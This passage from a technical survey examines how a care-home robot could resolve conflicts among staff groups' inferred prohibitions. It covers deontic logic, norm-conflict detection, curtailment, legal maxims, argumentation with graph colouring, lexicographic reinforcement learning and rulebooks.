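Standard deontic logic also contains the principle that "ought" implies "can". Together with step 3, that principle implies that $a\wedge b\wedge c$ is possible, which contradicts step 2. So the conflict itself is a contradiction in this logic, and a contradiction implies every statement, including that everything is obligatory.

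In the logic, one conflict anywhere makes every act obligatory everywhere. A conflict in the union of prohibitions has more limited effects. For example, a conflict at the door may close off the route that leads there, but it doesn't affect what the robot may do in the garden. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) conclude that an artificial agent needs one mechanism to stop inconsistencies from spreading and another to decide which norm to follow.

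### What it costs to stop the explosion

In 1962 the logician E. J. Lemmon proposed giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Conflicts then become consistent, but the explosion still follows because none of the five steps uses that principle.

Giving up aggregation blocks step 3, and Goble describes this as the leading alternative. But it also blocks conclusions the robot should draw when norms don't conflict. Suppose the kitchen staff require the robot to take supper to the dining room or the bedroom, and the night staff forbid the dining room. The robot should conclude that supper goes to the bedroom, but it needs aggregation to combine the two norms. The union of prohibitions is itself a form of aggregation, since it requires the robot to respect all the groups' prohibitions at once, so a designer who rejects aggregation in general also rejects the union.

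Giving up inheritance blocks step 5. In one of Goble's examples, a committee secretary ought to attend a meeting and take notes. Without inheritance, it no longer follows that she ought to attend. Allowing only this kind of simplification would bring back inheritance in full, given the principle that logically equivalent obligations are interchangeable.

A more radical repair is to reject step 4, and with it part of classical logic. In most such logics, "bedroom" also no longer follows from "dining room or bedroom" and "not the dining room", so the robot again cannot work out where supper goes. In *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), Goble had already tested several repairs against three criteria, found all of them unsatisfactory, and proposed a new logic that meets all three.

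One can also keep the groups' obligations separate, as $O_A$, $O_B$ and $O_C$. *Normative Conflicts in a Dynamic Logic of Norms and Codes* takes a related approach and analyses conflicts as holding between separate codes of norms. If aggregation applies only within a code, conflicts between codes do not cause deontic explosion. But the robot has one body and needs one policy, and three separate lists do not determine what it should do at the door.

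### Obligations that survive a conflict

Another tradition keeps all the principles but applies them only to final, or *all-things-considered*, obligations. These are the obligations that remain after weighing *prima facie* obligations, which hold unless something outweighs them. On the traditional account, a prima facie obligation becomes final if it outweighs every competitor. Goble shows that this fails for some three-way conflicts. At the door, any two of the three groups' prohibitions can be obeyed together, so no prohibition competes with any other one. All three therefore become final, even though they can't all be obeyed at once.

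An account that Goble finds more successful works down a ranked list of norms. It keeps the highest-ranked norm, then adds each later norm if the agent can obey it together with those already kept. If some norms are tied, the account repeats this for every way of breaking the ties, and the agent is obliged to do only what every resulting set of norms requires.

| Ranking of the groups | Groups kept | Actions left at the door |
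|---|---|---|
| All equal | A and B, A and C, or B and C | All five |
| A first, B and C equal | A and B, or A and C | Wait, knock, call |
| C first, A and B equal | A and C, or B and C | Knock, call, enter silently, leave the tray |
| C first, then A, then B | A and C | Knock, call |

If nobody ranks the norms, the robot is obliged only to do one of its five actions, which it would do anyway. The method avoids the contradiction but gives guidance only if somebody supplies priorities.

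### Finding conflicts between written norms

Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environment*, write that norm conflicts cause agents who want to comply "to experience a paralysis", because whatever they do or refrain from doing will violate a norm. This report calls that infeasibility, and a program that looks for such conflicts will not detect paralysis in the report's narrower sense.

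Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of conflict in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a condensed version of their 2017 survey. A *direct* conflict is between norms that regulate the same behaviour of the same agent in opposite ways, such as when one forbids it and another requires it. An *indirect* conflict is between norms about different but related behaviour. For example, if a robot must deliver a meal and may not enter the bedroom, the norms conflict only if delivering the meal involves entering the bedroom.

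Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2009) detect both kinds using *unification* and constraint solving. Unification matches expressions that contain variables. *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues, 2011) defines a unifier as a substitution for the variables that makes two expressions identical. Suppose the care-home robot has these two norms.

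| Norm | Act | Rooms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen staff require | enter room $X$ at time $S$ | 1 to 20 | 12:00 to 12:30 |
| Night staff forbid | enter room $Y$ at time $T$ | 16 to 30 | 12:00 to 15:00 |

Setting $X=Y$ and $S=T$ makes the two acts identical. A constraint solver then finds that both norms apply to rooms 16 to 20 between 12:00 and 12:30. If one norm were about entering and the other about calling, the expressions would not match, and the program would need further information to connect them.

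*Curtailment* resolves the conflict by narrowing one norm until the overlap disappears. If the prohibition gives way, the robot may enter rooms 16 to 20 between 12:00 and 12:30 and can bring lunch to all twenty residents. It still may not enter those rooms from 12:30 to 15:00, or rooms 21 to 30 from 12:00 to 15:00. The prohibition originally covered 15 rooms for 180 minutes, or 2,700 room-minutes. It loses five rooms for 30 minutes, or 150 room-minutes, which is less than 6% of its scope. If the duty gives way instead, it applies only to rooms 1 to 15, and five of the twenty residents get no lunch from the robot.

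An agent can sometimes obey both norms even when they overlap. In the 2011 paper's model, an agent violates an obligation only if it has not performed the act by the deadline. If the kitchen staff's period began at 11:30, the norms would still overlap, but the robot could visit rooms 16 to 20 before noon and obey both. A program that curtails every overlap would then weaken a prohibition unnecessarily.

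Inferred prohibitions cause the opposite difficulty. At the resident's door, all five norms are prohibitions, so a search for an act that one group requires and another forbids finds nothing. If a designer treated group B's habit of entering silently as permission to do so, the program would report a clash with group A. But a permission doesn't oblige the robot to act, so the robot could comply with both groups' norms by not entering silently. The real conflict arises because the robot has only five possible actions and the norms together forbid all of them.

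Checkers for indirect conflicts need facts of this kind. Da Silva, Braga and Zahn describe one in *Indirect Normative Conflict* (2015) that uses an *ontology*, a structured description of how behaviours, people and contexts are related. They also note that several existing approaches look for conflicts between pairs of norms. A pairwise checker would miss the three-way conflict at the door even with better facts, so the designer would still need the linear program described earlier.

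Once the designer knows that A, B and C are jointly infeasible, curtailment can still resolve the conflict by removing some state-action pairs from one group's prohibition and leaving the rest in force. Narrowing group C's prohibition would resolve the conflict but leave the resident without the meal, as would dropping group C.

### Ways of choosing the norm that gives way

Santos and colleagues divide methods of resolving conflicts into *prioritisation*, in which one norm overrides another, and *adjustment*, in which one norm changes. Most of the methods they survey use prioritisation. Curtailment is a form of adjustment, but it also needs a way to choose which norm to narrow.

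Some methods base that choice on the agent's own goals. One architecture that Santos and colleagues describe adds the agent's motivation to fulfil the first norm to its motivation to violate the second, then compares the total with the reverse combination. Suppose a robot's only motivation is its task reward and it always obeys group C. If violating A's prohibitions lets it enter silently for a reward of 2, and violating B's lets it knock for a reward of 1, it will violate A's. The method therefore sets aside the norm that hinders the robot most, however much that norm matters to the people who hold it.

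Other methods rank the institutions or roles behind the norms, always let permissions and duties override prohibitions, or always let prohibitions override them. Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. They also found hardly any work on the ethics of resolving conflicts, which they call an important gap. For written norms, designers can often avoid the ethical question by borrowing priorities from law.

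### The legal maxims applied to learned norms

Lawyers traditionally use three maxims to resolve conflicts between laws. *Lex superior* gives priority to the norm from the higher authority, *lex posterior* to the later norm, and *lex specialis* to the more specific one. All three require information that recordings of behaviour may not contain.

Lex superior, the rule that a higher authority's norm prevails, works within a chain of command. Vasconcelos and colleagues model authority formally for this purpose. The day staff and night staff may have the same manager, but the manager did not issue the custom against silent entry and may never have heard of it. Relatives, visiting nurses and residents may have no common superior at all. A designer could rank the groups by seniority or size, but the ranking would be the designer's own decision about whose objections count for more.

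Norms can still conflict when each group's authority is clearly separated. Jiang, Aldewereld and colleagues (2013) model organisations in which several institutions regulate the same participants, each with its own *governance scope*, or remit. In the care home, group B could be responsible for noise, group C for the timing of meals, and group A for hygiene and for how the robot enters a room. This division would prevent group B from making rules about food, but it would not resolve the conflict at the door, because each of the five prohibitions there falls within the remit of the group that holds it.

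Lex posterior, the rule that a later law overrides an earlier one, requires a date of enactment, and a custom doesn't have one. The data include only the dates of the recordings. If a technician recorded group A in March and group B in June, B's prohibitions would override A's, and the robot would enter silently. If the technician had recorded them in the opposite order, the robot would knock, even though the customs were the same. Dates are more useful within one group. If the day staff entered silently until April and never afterwards, the later recordings are better evidence of what they object to now.

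Lex specialis looks more promising because it depends on the content of the norms. The philosopher John Horty gives the example of a rule against eating with your fingers and a rule to eat asparagus with your fingers. The second rule is an exception to the first, and it would be pointless if people always followed the first.

With learned norms, however, specificity depends on how the program describes the world. Suppose group A never silently enters any of the 20 rooms in its recordings. A learner that can forbid an action everywhere will infer "never enter silently", while one that can only forbid an action in a particular room will infer 20 prohibitions, including "never enter silently at room 12". The prohibition for room 12 is more specific than group B's general rule against knocking and would override it, but the prohibition for all rooms would not. An engineer's choice of features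 would therefore determine which group prevails, even though the recordings are the same. If the learner describes every prohibition by the state in which it applies, all five prohibitions at the door have the same condition, so none is more specific than the others.

The maxim that the more specific rule prevails also requires one rule's condition to include the other's. A rule about residents on medication and a rule about the corridor at night overlap, but neither is an exception to the other, so the maxim doesn't determine which gives way.

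The maxims can therefore help where a care home has written rules, or where staff can say when and why a custom began. If there are only recordings, whoever applies the maxims has to supply the missing authority, date or description, and these additions decide which norm gives way.

### Argumentation and graph colouring

Argumentation theory offers methods for choosing a coherent set of norms from a larger set. In the framework that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, some arguments attack others. A set of arguments is *admissible* if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member.

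Joyce's master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020), combines this framework with graph colouring. It represents each norm as a point and draws a line between any two that conflict. A program then colours the points so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. A scoring rule picks the best colour, and the agent keeps the norms of that colour and drops the rest. A refined version then restores any dropped norm that conflicts with none of those kept.

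The scoring rule can favour the colour with the most norms, or it can use a ranking based on one of the legal maxims. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one norm conflicts with four others that are compatible with each other, so the program uses two colours. If the rule counts norms, the agent keeps the four and drops the one. If the rule uses a ranking and the single norm outranks the others, its colour gets four points for winning four conflicts and the other colour gets none, so the agent keeps one norm and drops four.

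Joyce proves that the chosen set is always admissible, but this guarantees only that the set has no internal conflicts. Joyce assumes that every conflict is mutual, so each norm attacks whatever attacks it, and any set without internal conflicts is therefore admissible.

A graph of pairs also cannot represent the conflict at the resident's door. Any two groups' prohibitions leave the robot an action, so the graph has no lines, all three prohibitions get the same colour, and the program keeps all three even though the robot cannot obey them together. A designer could also draw a line between two groups that together paralyse the robot. That would join A and B, and the program would then keep C and either A or B. But this works only because a pair causes the paralysis. If three groups each forbade a different one of three useful actions, every pair would leave one useful action and the graph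 would again have no lines.

Joyce tested the two versions that drop norms on random graphs of 16 norms with 1 to 240 conflicts, counting each direction of a conflict separately, and ran ten trials for each number of conflicts. Both versions kept more norms than an earlier method by Oren and colleagues that removes conflicting norms at random. When the program chose the colour with the most norms, it kept about as many as Oren and colleagues had reported for the largest conflict-free set.

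The comparison with that earlier work needs caution. In it, the method that selects the largest admissible set keeps more norms than the method that selects the largest conflict-free set. This is impossible if both methods work on the same graph and the counts mean the same thing, because every admissible set is conflict-free. Joyce made the comparison by laying the new charts over images of the old ones, without rerunning the earlier methods.

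Joyce ran a further test with 250 trials for each number of conflicts, scoring the kept norms by importance. The score rose by one point for each conflict with a less important norm and fell by one for each conflict with a more important norm. Restoring compatible norms afterwards did not change this score.

None of these tests gave an agent a task, so they show how many norms remain and how highly those norms rank, but not whether an agent that follows them can act or accomplish anything. Work on argumentation has since moved toward more complicated conflicts. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) presents a calculus that handles dilemmas, exceptions and contrary-to-duty norms together, because most earlier systems do not model how these interact.

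### Dropping a norm for good

For the tested versions, Joyce adopts Oren and colleagues' assumption that an agent in a conflict must permanently drop a norm. The agent then doesn't have to reason about norms while it works. But most of the conflicts in the care home arise only in particular states. Dropping the night staff's rule about rooms 16 to 30 would remove the whole rule to resolve a clash that affects less than 6% of its scope. The robot could then enter rooms 21 to 30 during rest time, although it has no meals to deliver there.

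Joyce's other two versions use curtailment. They go through the colours from best to worst and admit every norm, but the agent ignores a lower-ranked norm whenever a conflicting higher-ranked norm applies and the agent can follow it. The dissertation argues that these versions are better than the others because they keep every norm in some form, but does not test them. Curtailment may also leave very little of a norm. In Joyce's example, a worker should focus on work from 9:00 to 17:00 and take a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00. Curtailing the work rule leaves seven hours of work and a lunch break, but if the work rule ranks higher, the program curtails the lunch rule instead and the worker gets no break.

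If the model is finite, the designer can curtail a prohibition before deployment by removing the relevant state-action pairs from it. The robot still consults a fixed list and needs no extra reasoning while it works. At the resident's door, removing one pair (knocking at that door) from group B's prohibition is enough to let the robot deliver the meal. The bans on calling out and on knocking at every other door stay in force. The designer then has to rerun the dead-end procedure, because the door now has a permitted action and the corridor and lift that led to it may be usable again. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the agent decide while it is running, with a penalty for temporarily suspending a norm, as a later section describes.

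Permanent removal is still the right choice for a false prohibition. If the designer investigates the conflict and learns that the night staff never minded knocking, an exception at one door would leave the mistaken prohibition in force at all the others. Permanently removing one norm can also be suitable when two norms conflict wherever they apply, since making an exception for every conflict would leave nothing of that norm anyway.

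An exception can be only as narrow as the robot's description of its situation allows. The three groups clash only when a resident has to eat soon after medication. If the robot's state doesn't record medication, the robot cannot tell these residents from the others, and the exception for knocking has to cover every door where such a resident might live. The same group may also have to give way repeatedly. If twelve residents on the corridor take medication with their meals and group B gives way each time, its members will hear twelve knocks at every mealtime, even though each exception covers only one door.

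## Ranking the groups' prohibitions in strict order

Instead of writing an exception for each conflict, a designer can rank the groups once and let the ranking settle every conflict. *Lexicographic optimisation* applies the ranking the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. The robot first finds the policies that minimise violations of the top group's prohibition. Among those, it keeps the ones that minimise violations of the second group's prohibition, and so on down the list. The task reward comes last and decides only between policies that tie on every group's prohibition.

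### Minimising violations one group at a time

Number the groups by rank, and let $J_i(\pi)$ again be the expected violation of group $i$'s prohibition under policy $\pi$. Starting from the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, each group keeps only the policies that are best for it:

$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}:\ J_i(\pi)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')\Big\}.$$

After the last of the $n$ groups, the robot takes the policy in $\Pi_n$ with the highest reward.

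In a finite problem with discounting, this procedure always returns a policy. The occupancy measures of all policies form a closed and bounded set, and $J_1$ is linear in them, so some policy attains its minimum. The occupancy measures that attain it form another closed and bounded set, so the same argument applies to $J_2$ and to every later step. A lowest achievable number of violations therefore exists even when a budget of zero is impossible to meet. A designer who knows the model can find the policy with $n+1$ linear programs, one for each group and one for the reward.

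At the resident's door, two rankings give these results.

| Step | A over B over C | C over A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the first group | Knock, call, wait | Knock, call, enter silently, leave the tray |
| Then best for the second | Wait | Knock, call |
| Then best for the third | Wait, which violates C's prohibition | Knock, call, which both violate B's prohibition |
| Then the highest reward | Wait, worth 0 | Knock or call, worth 1 |

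The robot can obey any two of these groups at once, so it breaks only prohibitions from the group ranked last, and the order of the other two makes no difference. If group A is ranked last, the robot enters silently.

Ranking the groups resolves infeasibility but not paralysis. If some policy satisfies every prohibition, the minimum violation is zero at every step, so any ranking keeps exactly the policies that satisfy them all. When the robot has only groups A and B to obey, it waits regardless of which group ranks first.

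The robot that started in the kitchen, with the lift and the narrow corridor ahead of it, can likewise stay there all day without violating anything. Under the ranking C over A over B, it would knock if it were already at the door, but going there would violate B's prohibition, so it never leaves the kitchen. The designer has to rank something that requires delivering the meal, such as the staff's instruction to deliver it by half past twelve, above the prohibitions that prevent it.

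The designer can also move the task reward up the list. If the reward ranks below group A but above group B, the robot knocks even when A and B are the only groups. Group B's prohibition then affects the robot's choice only where obeying it doesn't reduce the reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes both arrangements for an agent that learns to follow norms. In one, the agent minimises violations first and maximises its reward last. In the other, reaching a goal state ranks above one of the levels of norm compliance.

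### Learning a ranked policy

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present two families of algorithms for an agent that does not know the model. The first uses *action values*. For each objective $i$, the agent learns an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the total it will collect if it performs action $a$ in state $s$ and continues as planned. For a prohibition, each violation counts as $-1$. In each state, the agent then filters its actions one objective at a time:

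$$\Delta_i=\Big\{a\in\Delta_{i-1}:\ Q_i(s,a)\ge\max_{a'\in\Delta_{i-1}}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\Big\},$$

where $\Delta_0$ contains every action and $\tau$ is a small tolerance, or *slack*.

Without slack, estimation errors would keep lower-ranked prohibitions from affecting the choice. Suppose group C ranks first and none of the four ways of delivering the meal violates its prohibition, but the robot's estimates range from 0.001 violations for silent entry to 0.002 for knocking. With $\tau=0$, only silent entry passes the first filter, so the robot enters silently even though group A prohibits it. With $\tau=0.01$, all four pass, and A's prohibition then removes silent entry and leaving the tray.

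Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite problem if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the slack is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' true values. (This must mean the smallest nonzero difference, since lower levels matter only when actions tie.) They call the condition on slack quite strong, because designers generally can't know that difference in advance. To try every action infinitely often, the robot has to keep violating prohibitions while it learns, and they claim safety only for the final policy.

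They prove that, for any slack $\tau$, the loss on each of the top two objectives is eventually at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this allows one extra discounted violation of the top group's prohibition. No such bound holds for the third objective or any below it, because an action that is slightly worse for the first objective can pass the filter whatever its value for the third. In the care home, the guarantee would not cover the third group or the meal itself.

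The second family adjusts the policy directly by following gradients. The program first improves the policy for objective 1. It then improves the policy for objective 2 while keeping objective 1 within $\tau$ of the level already reached, and so on. Skalse and colleagues enforce these limits with Lagrange multipliers and optimize all the objectives at once, with slower learning rates for the lower-ranked ones.

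Each group's limit is a level that the policy has already achieved, plus some slack, so the Slater condition holds. The multipliers therefore do not have to grow forever, whereas they did at the door with budgets of 0.3. If the ranking is C over A over B and the slack stays at 0.05, the lowest achievable violation rate for B is 90%, because the robot can violate each of the other two prohibitions in 5% of deliveries. The algorithm shrinks the slack towards zero during training.

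Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic methods with three earlier methods for constrained reinforcement learning (RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC) in three simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. The earlier methods had a limit on cost, while the lexicographic methods minimised cost first and then maximised reward. Of the lexicographic methods, LDQN is based on action values, and LA2C and LPPO are based on gradients. The paper plots learning curves without listing final scores, so its results are rankings of the methods.

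| Task | Cost limit for the rivals | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe region | 10 | All quite safe except VaR_AC | LDQN highest among the safer methods, LA2C and LPPO lowest |
| Cross a grid without entering unsafe squares | 5 | LDQN safest, AproPO poor, the rest similar | LA2C and LPPO highest, LDQN none |
| Drive through a busy intersection | 1 | All about as many collisions as a random agent | LA2C and RCPO highest among the constrained methods |

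LDQN mostly stayed near the start of the grid, which looks like paralysis. The agent moves in a random direction in 10% of steps, so crossing the grid risks landing on an unsafe square. If every route is riskier than staying put, an agent that puts safety strictly first should stay put.

The opposite problem occurred at the intersection, where none of the methods learned to avoid collisions but they still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. In a care home, a robot that failed this way would carry on with its deliveries without having learned to respect the top group's prohibition.

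### Thresholds and goals that the agent never reaches

Slack is relative to the best achievable result. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies fixed *thresholds* instead. In its example, a traveller with slack accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one, while a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes. All results that meet the threshold count as equally good, and the next objective decides among them.

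A threshold on violations is a violation budget that also has a rank. Thresholds change the result at the door if the robot can randomise and each group has a budget of 0.3. No policy can meet all three budgets, so the robot meets those of the two higher-ranked groups, and the last group bears the remaining violations.

| Group ranked last | Strict order | Budgets of 0.3 in ranked order |
|---|---|---|
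| C | Always waits (reward 0) | 40% waiting, 30% silent entry, 30% knocking (reward 0.9) |
| B | Always knocks or calls (reward 1) | 40% knocking or calling, 30% silent entry, 30% waiting (reward 1.0) |
| A | Always enters silently (reward 2) | 40% silent entry, 30% knocking, 30% waiting (reward 1.1) |

The last group's violations fall from 100% of deliveries to 40%. But when group A or B is ranked last, the resident now misses 30% of the meals that would have arrived under the strict order, because group C's budget allows that much waiting. Setting group C's budget to zero would prevent this.

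Learning with thresholds is difficult. The usual method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, adapts ordinary Q-learning, which relies on an equation linking the value of a state to the values of the states that follow. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation no longer holds with thresholds. Vamplew and colleagues had earlier found that the method fails when rewards for the thresholded objective accumulate along the way, because it cannot account for what the agent has already received. Violation budgets have this problem because violations add up over time. A robot that has used up group A's budget by noon should behave differently from one that hasn't, but the state doesn't record whether the budget has been used up.

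Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure, which matters to a designer who ranks the meal first to avoid paralysis. In their small maze, the main objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The care home equivalent would be a robot that earns 1 when the resident gets the meal, with a threshold of 1 and a second objective of staying out of a corridor where people are sleeping.

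- With a discount factor of 0.9, only the final act of delivery is worth 1. Every earlier action is worth 0.9 or less and misses the threshold, so the robot attends to the meal alone and drives through the corridor even if a quiet route exists.
- Without discounting, every action that leaves a later delivery possible is worth 1, including waiting in the kitchen. Every such action passes, the second objective decides, and the robot can put off the delivery forever.

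Using slack instead of a threshold does not solve the problem if the same slack applies in every state.

Their own method avoids action values. It improves the policy for the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, and alters the direction of each step to protect the objectives ranked above it. An earlier method required only that the step not point against the gradient of a higher objective. That guarantees protection only for infinitely small steps, because if the higher objective curves downwards, even a step at right angles to its gradient lowers it. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require each step to lie inside a cone around the gradient of each higher objective, at an angle of at most $90^\circ-\Delta$ from that gradient. A larger $\Delta$ makes the method more cautious. If no direction lies in all the cones, the program stops.

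In one maze, where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of 100 test episodes. In another, where reaching the goal came first, 4 of 10 did. Since Q-learning with thresholds could not solve either kind of problem, these results show that a solution can be learned. But a method that fails in six runs out of ten is not ready for a care home. In a third task, with six objectives, the method succeeded only with a suitable $\Delta$.

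The stopping rule also causes trouble when the budgets are infeasible. At the door, with C ranked over A over B and budgets of 0.3, the program stops when B's violation rate reaches 40%, since any further improvement for B would harm A or C. It never goes on to consider the reward, so the robot might leave trays on the floor even though entering silently would violate the same group's prohibition and earn twice the reward. Later work on the problem includes *LPPG-RL* (2025), another method that projects policy gradients, and *LexiSafe* (2026), which ranks safety above reward for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings.

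### The preferences behind a strict order

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what preferences a strict order represents. It considers preferences between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and states these axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$ |
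| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better |
| Memorylessness | An event either leaves preferences about what follows unchanged or makes whatever follows irrelevant |
| Safety First | Any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one |

The classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern combines the first three with *Continuity*. If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, Continuity requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$ to be as good as $q$. A single number can then represent each outcome's value. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without Continuity the value becomes a list of numbers, compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues keep Continuity among safe outcomes and add Safety First. The list then has two entries, the probability of safety and the expected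 reward.

A critic would reject the Safety First axiom. If the unsafe outcome is startling a resident by entering silently, the axiom makes a certain missed meal better than a meal with a one-in-a-billion chance of startling her. Most carers would accept some small risk of startling a resident to get her fed, so they accept Continuity here. Safety First is more plausible for outcomes such as a resident's death, although even there carers take small risks every time they help someone out of bed. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases in which people cannot trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

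Their model of a single unsafe outcome also handles repeated violations badly. Nothing that happens after an unsafe event matters in the model, so a robot that startled one resident at breakfast would have no reason to avoid startling another at lunch. Counting violations, as the procedure at the door does, avoids this problem.

Designers who accept the axioms get simpler policies. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite problem has an optimal policy that never randomises, doesn't depend on the past and is best from every starting state. The proof assumes that the multipliers that act as discount factors are all below 1, although their own model of an unsafe outcome uses a multiplier of exactly 1 for the probability of safety. A constrained Markov decision process does not always have such a policy, and the door example with budgets of 0.4 has none.

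### Groups that nobody can rank

A critic might also reject Completeness. Perhaps the comfort of the day staff's residents is neither more important than the night staff's quiet, nor less, nor equally important. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that allows for this, developed at nuTonomy for self-driving cars. A *rule* scores how badly an outcome violates some requirement. A *rulebook* is a set of rules in which one rule may rank above another, equal it in rank, or be incomparable to it. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $x$ violates some higher-ranked rule less.

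Censi and colleagues use "*no* concept of infeasibility", because a car still has to pick the least catastrophic option when all of them are bad. They also want each rule to measure how much it is violated. A speed rule, for instance, should count how long the car was above the limit, so that a car forced to speed will do so only briefly.

In one rulebook example, a car meets a stationary vehicle and can stop behind it, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Getting past ranks highest, so stopping is ruled out. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle are incomparable, so the rulebook doesn't determine which way past to take. In a test, the planner crossed the boundary when the developers ranked clearance above lane-keeping, and stayed in its lane when they reversed the ranking.

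Suppose that, at the resident's door, the three groups are all incomparable and the task reward ranks below them. Entering silently beats leaving the tray, because both violate A's prohibition equally and silent entry earns more. The other comparisons are undecided, so the robot may enter silently, knock, call or wait. Ranking C above the other two is enough to rule out waiting, so the resident eats without anyone having to decide between the day staff and the night staff.

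The robot still has to do one of the remaining actions. Censi and colleagues value incomparability because it leaves developers free to choose details "that we do not care about". That reason fits the shape of a car's path better than a conflict between groups, where each group cares and nobody has found a way to compare their claims. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) treats incomparable legal concerns more like such a conflict. A gain in one concern cannot compensate for a loss in another, and the method accepts every optimal trade-off between them. The designer still needs a way to choose among the accepted options, and can ask the groups, alternate between them so that the same group doesn't always give way, or leave the choice to whatever the software happens to do.

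The designer can also rank the groups' prohibitions equally. Censi and colleagues allow developers to merge equally ranked rules into a single score, such as a weighted sum, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank corresponds to the usual weighted methods. Merging the prohibitions this way requires deciding how much a violation of one group's prohibition counts relative to a violation of another's, which people who consider the groups incomparable would refuse to do.

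Adding a group to a rulebook also differs from adding one to a union, because a new rule can overturn existing preferences unless it ranks below every other rule, as Censi and colleagues warn. A designer who heeds this warning will rank each newly observed group last, so the order in which groups were recorded will again decide whose prohibitions give way.

### Objections to a strict order

The lowest-ranked group loses every conflict that obeying it alone would resolve. If C ranks over A and A over B, the night staff (group B) lose each time, as they would with repeated exceptions to their rule. A defender of the ranking can reply that the robot still obeys B's prohibition whenever no higher group's prohibition conflicts with it. That is better for B than having the designer delete its prohibition, but B still loses repeatedly. Ranked budgets or a rotating order would spread the losses among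 the groups, though if a rotation ever puts group C last, somebody will miss a meal.

The order can also depend on circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. In the care home, C could rank first for residents who have just taken medication and lower for the others.

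A more damaging objection is that a trivial gain on the top group's prohibition outweighs any loss on the lower ones. Suppose every action except waiting carries a one-in-a-million chance that a motor fault pushes the robot silently through the door. Under the ranking A over C over B, the robot waits, even though the designer ranked C second so that the resident would eat. When outcomes are uncertain, exact ties are rare, so the top group's prohibition would determine almost everything the robot does.

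Slack removes this absurdity but can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose three routes have a 0%, 0.8% and 1.6% chance of violating group A's prohibition and earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the slack is 1 percentage point. In pairwise choices, the robot prefers the second route to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, which violates Transitivity. When all three are available, it takes the second, but if the first route closes, it switches to the third, even though it was not using the first. A fixed threshold of 1% avoids the circle because the third route then always loses to the other two. However, to set that threshold, the designer must decide how much risk of violating group A's prohibition a meal is worth. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) instead starts with numerical weights and approaches a strict order by making the lower rules more and more negligible.

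False prohibitions also do the most harm in the top-ranked group. When A ranks above C and C above B, the robot knocks or calls. If the learner wrongly adds both actions to A's list, waiting becomes the only action without a recorded objection from A, and the resident goes without food because of a rule that nobody holds. If the learner made the same mistake about a fourth group ranked last, the robot would still knock or call, because the higher groups would already have eliminated everything else. In a union of prohibitions, both mistakes do equal damage. Ranking can also hide the mistake, since the program always returns a policy and never reports infeasibility. The designer can detect such cases by recording the minimum violation at each level, because any value above zero identifies a group whose prohibition the policy violates.

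Censi and colleagues limit this risk by putting hand-written rules for human safety at the top and letting cars learn lower rules, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, from local driving. They argue that even malicious data then cannot compromise safety. A designer who has only recordings could rank prohibitions by the strength of the evidence for them, but strong evidence for a prohibition does not make it important. Group C's ban on waiting was the hardest of the five to detect, so this method would rank it last and the robot would break it by waiting.

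Someone has to choose the order. Legal maxims can supply one for written rules, but seldom for customs inferred from recordings. Censi and colleagues conclude that national and global regulation should set priorities concerning safety and liability, after informed public debate, and that engineers should not choose them. In their tests, changing the order changed what a simulated car did. Travelling at 9.5 metres per second, the car suddenly faced two vehicles 12 metres ahead and could not stop in time. When all collisions ranked equally, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions for which it would be at fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic, at a higher expected speed.

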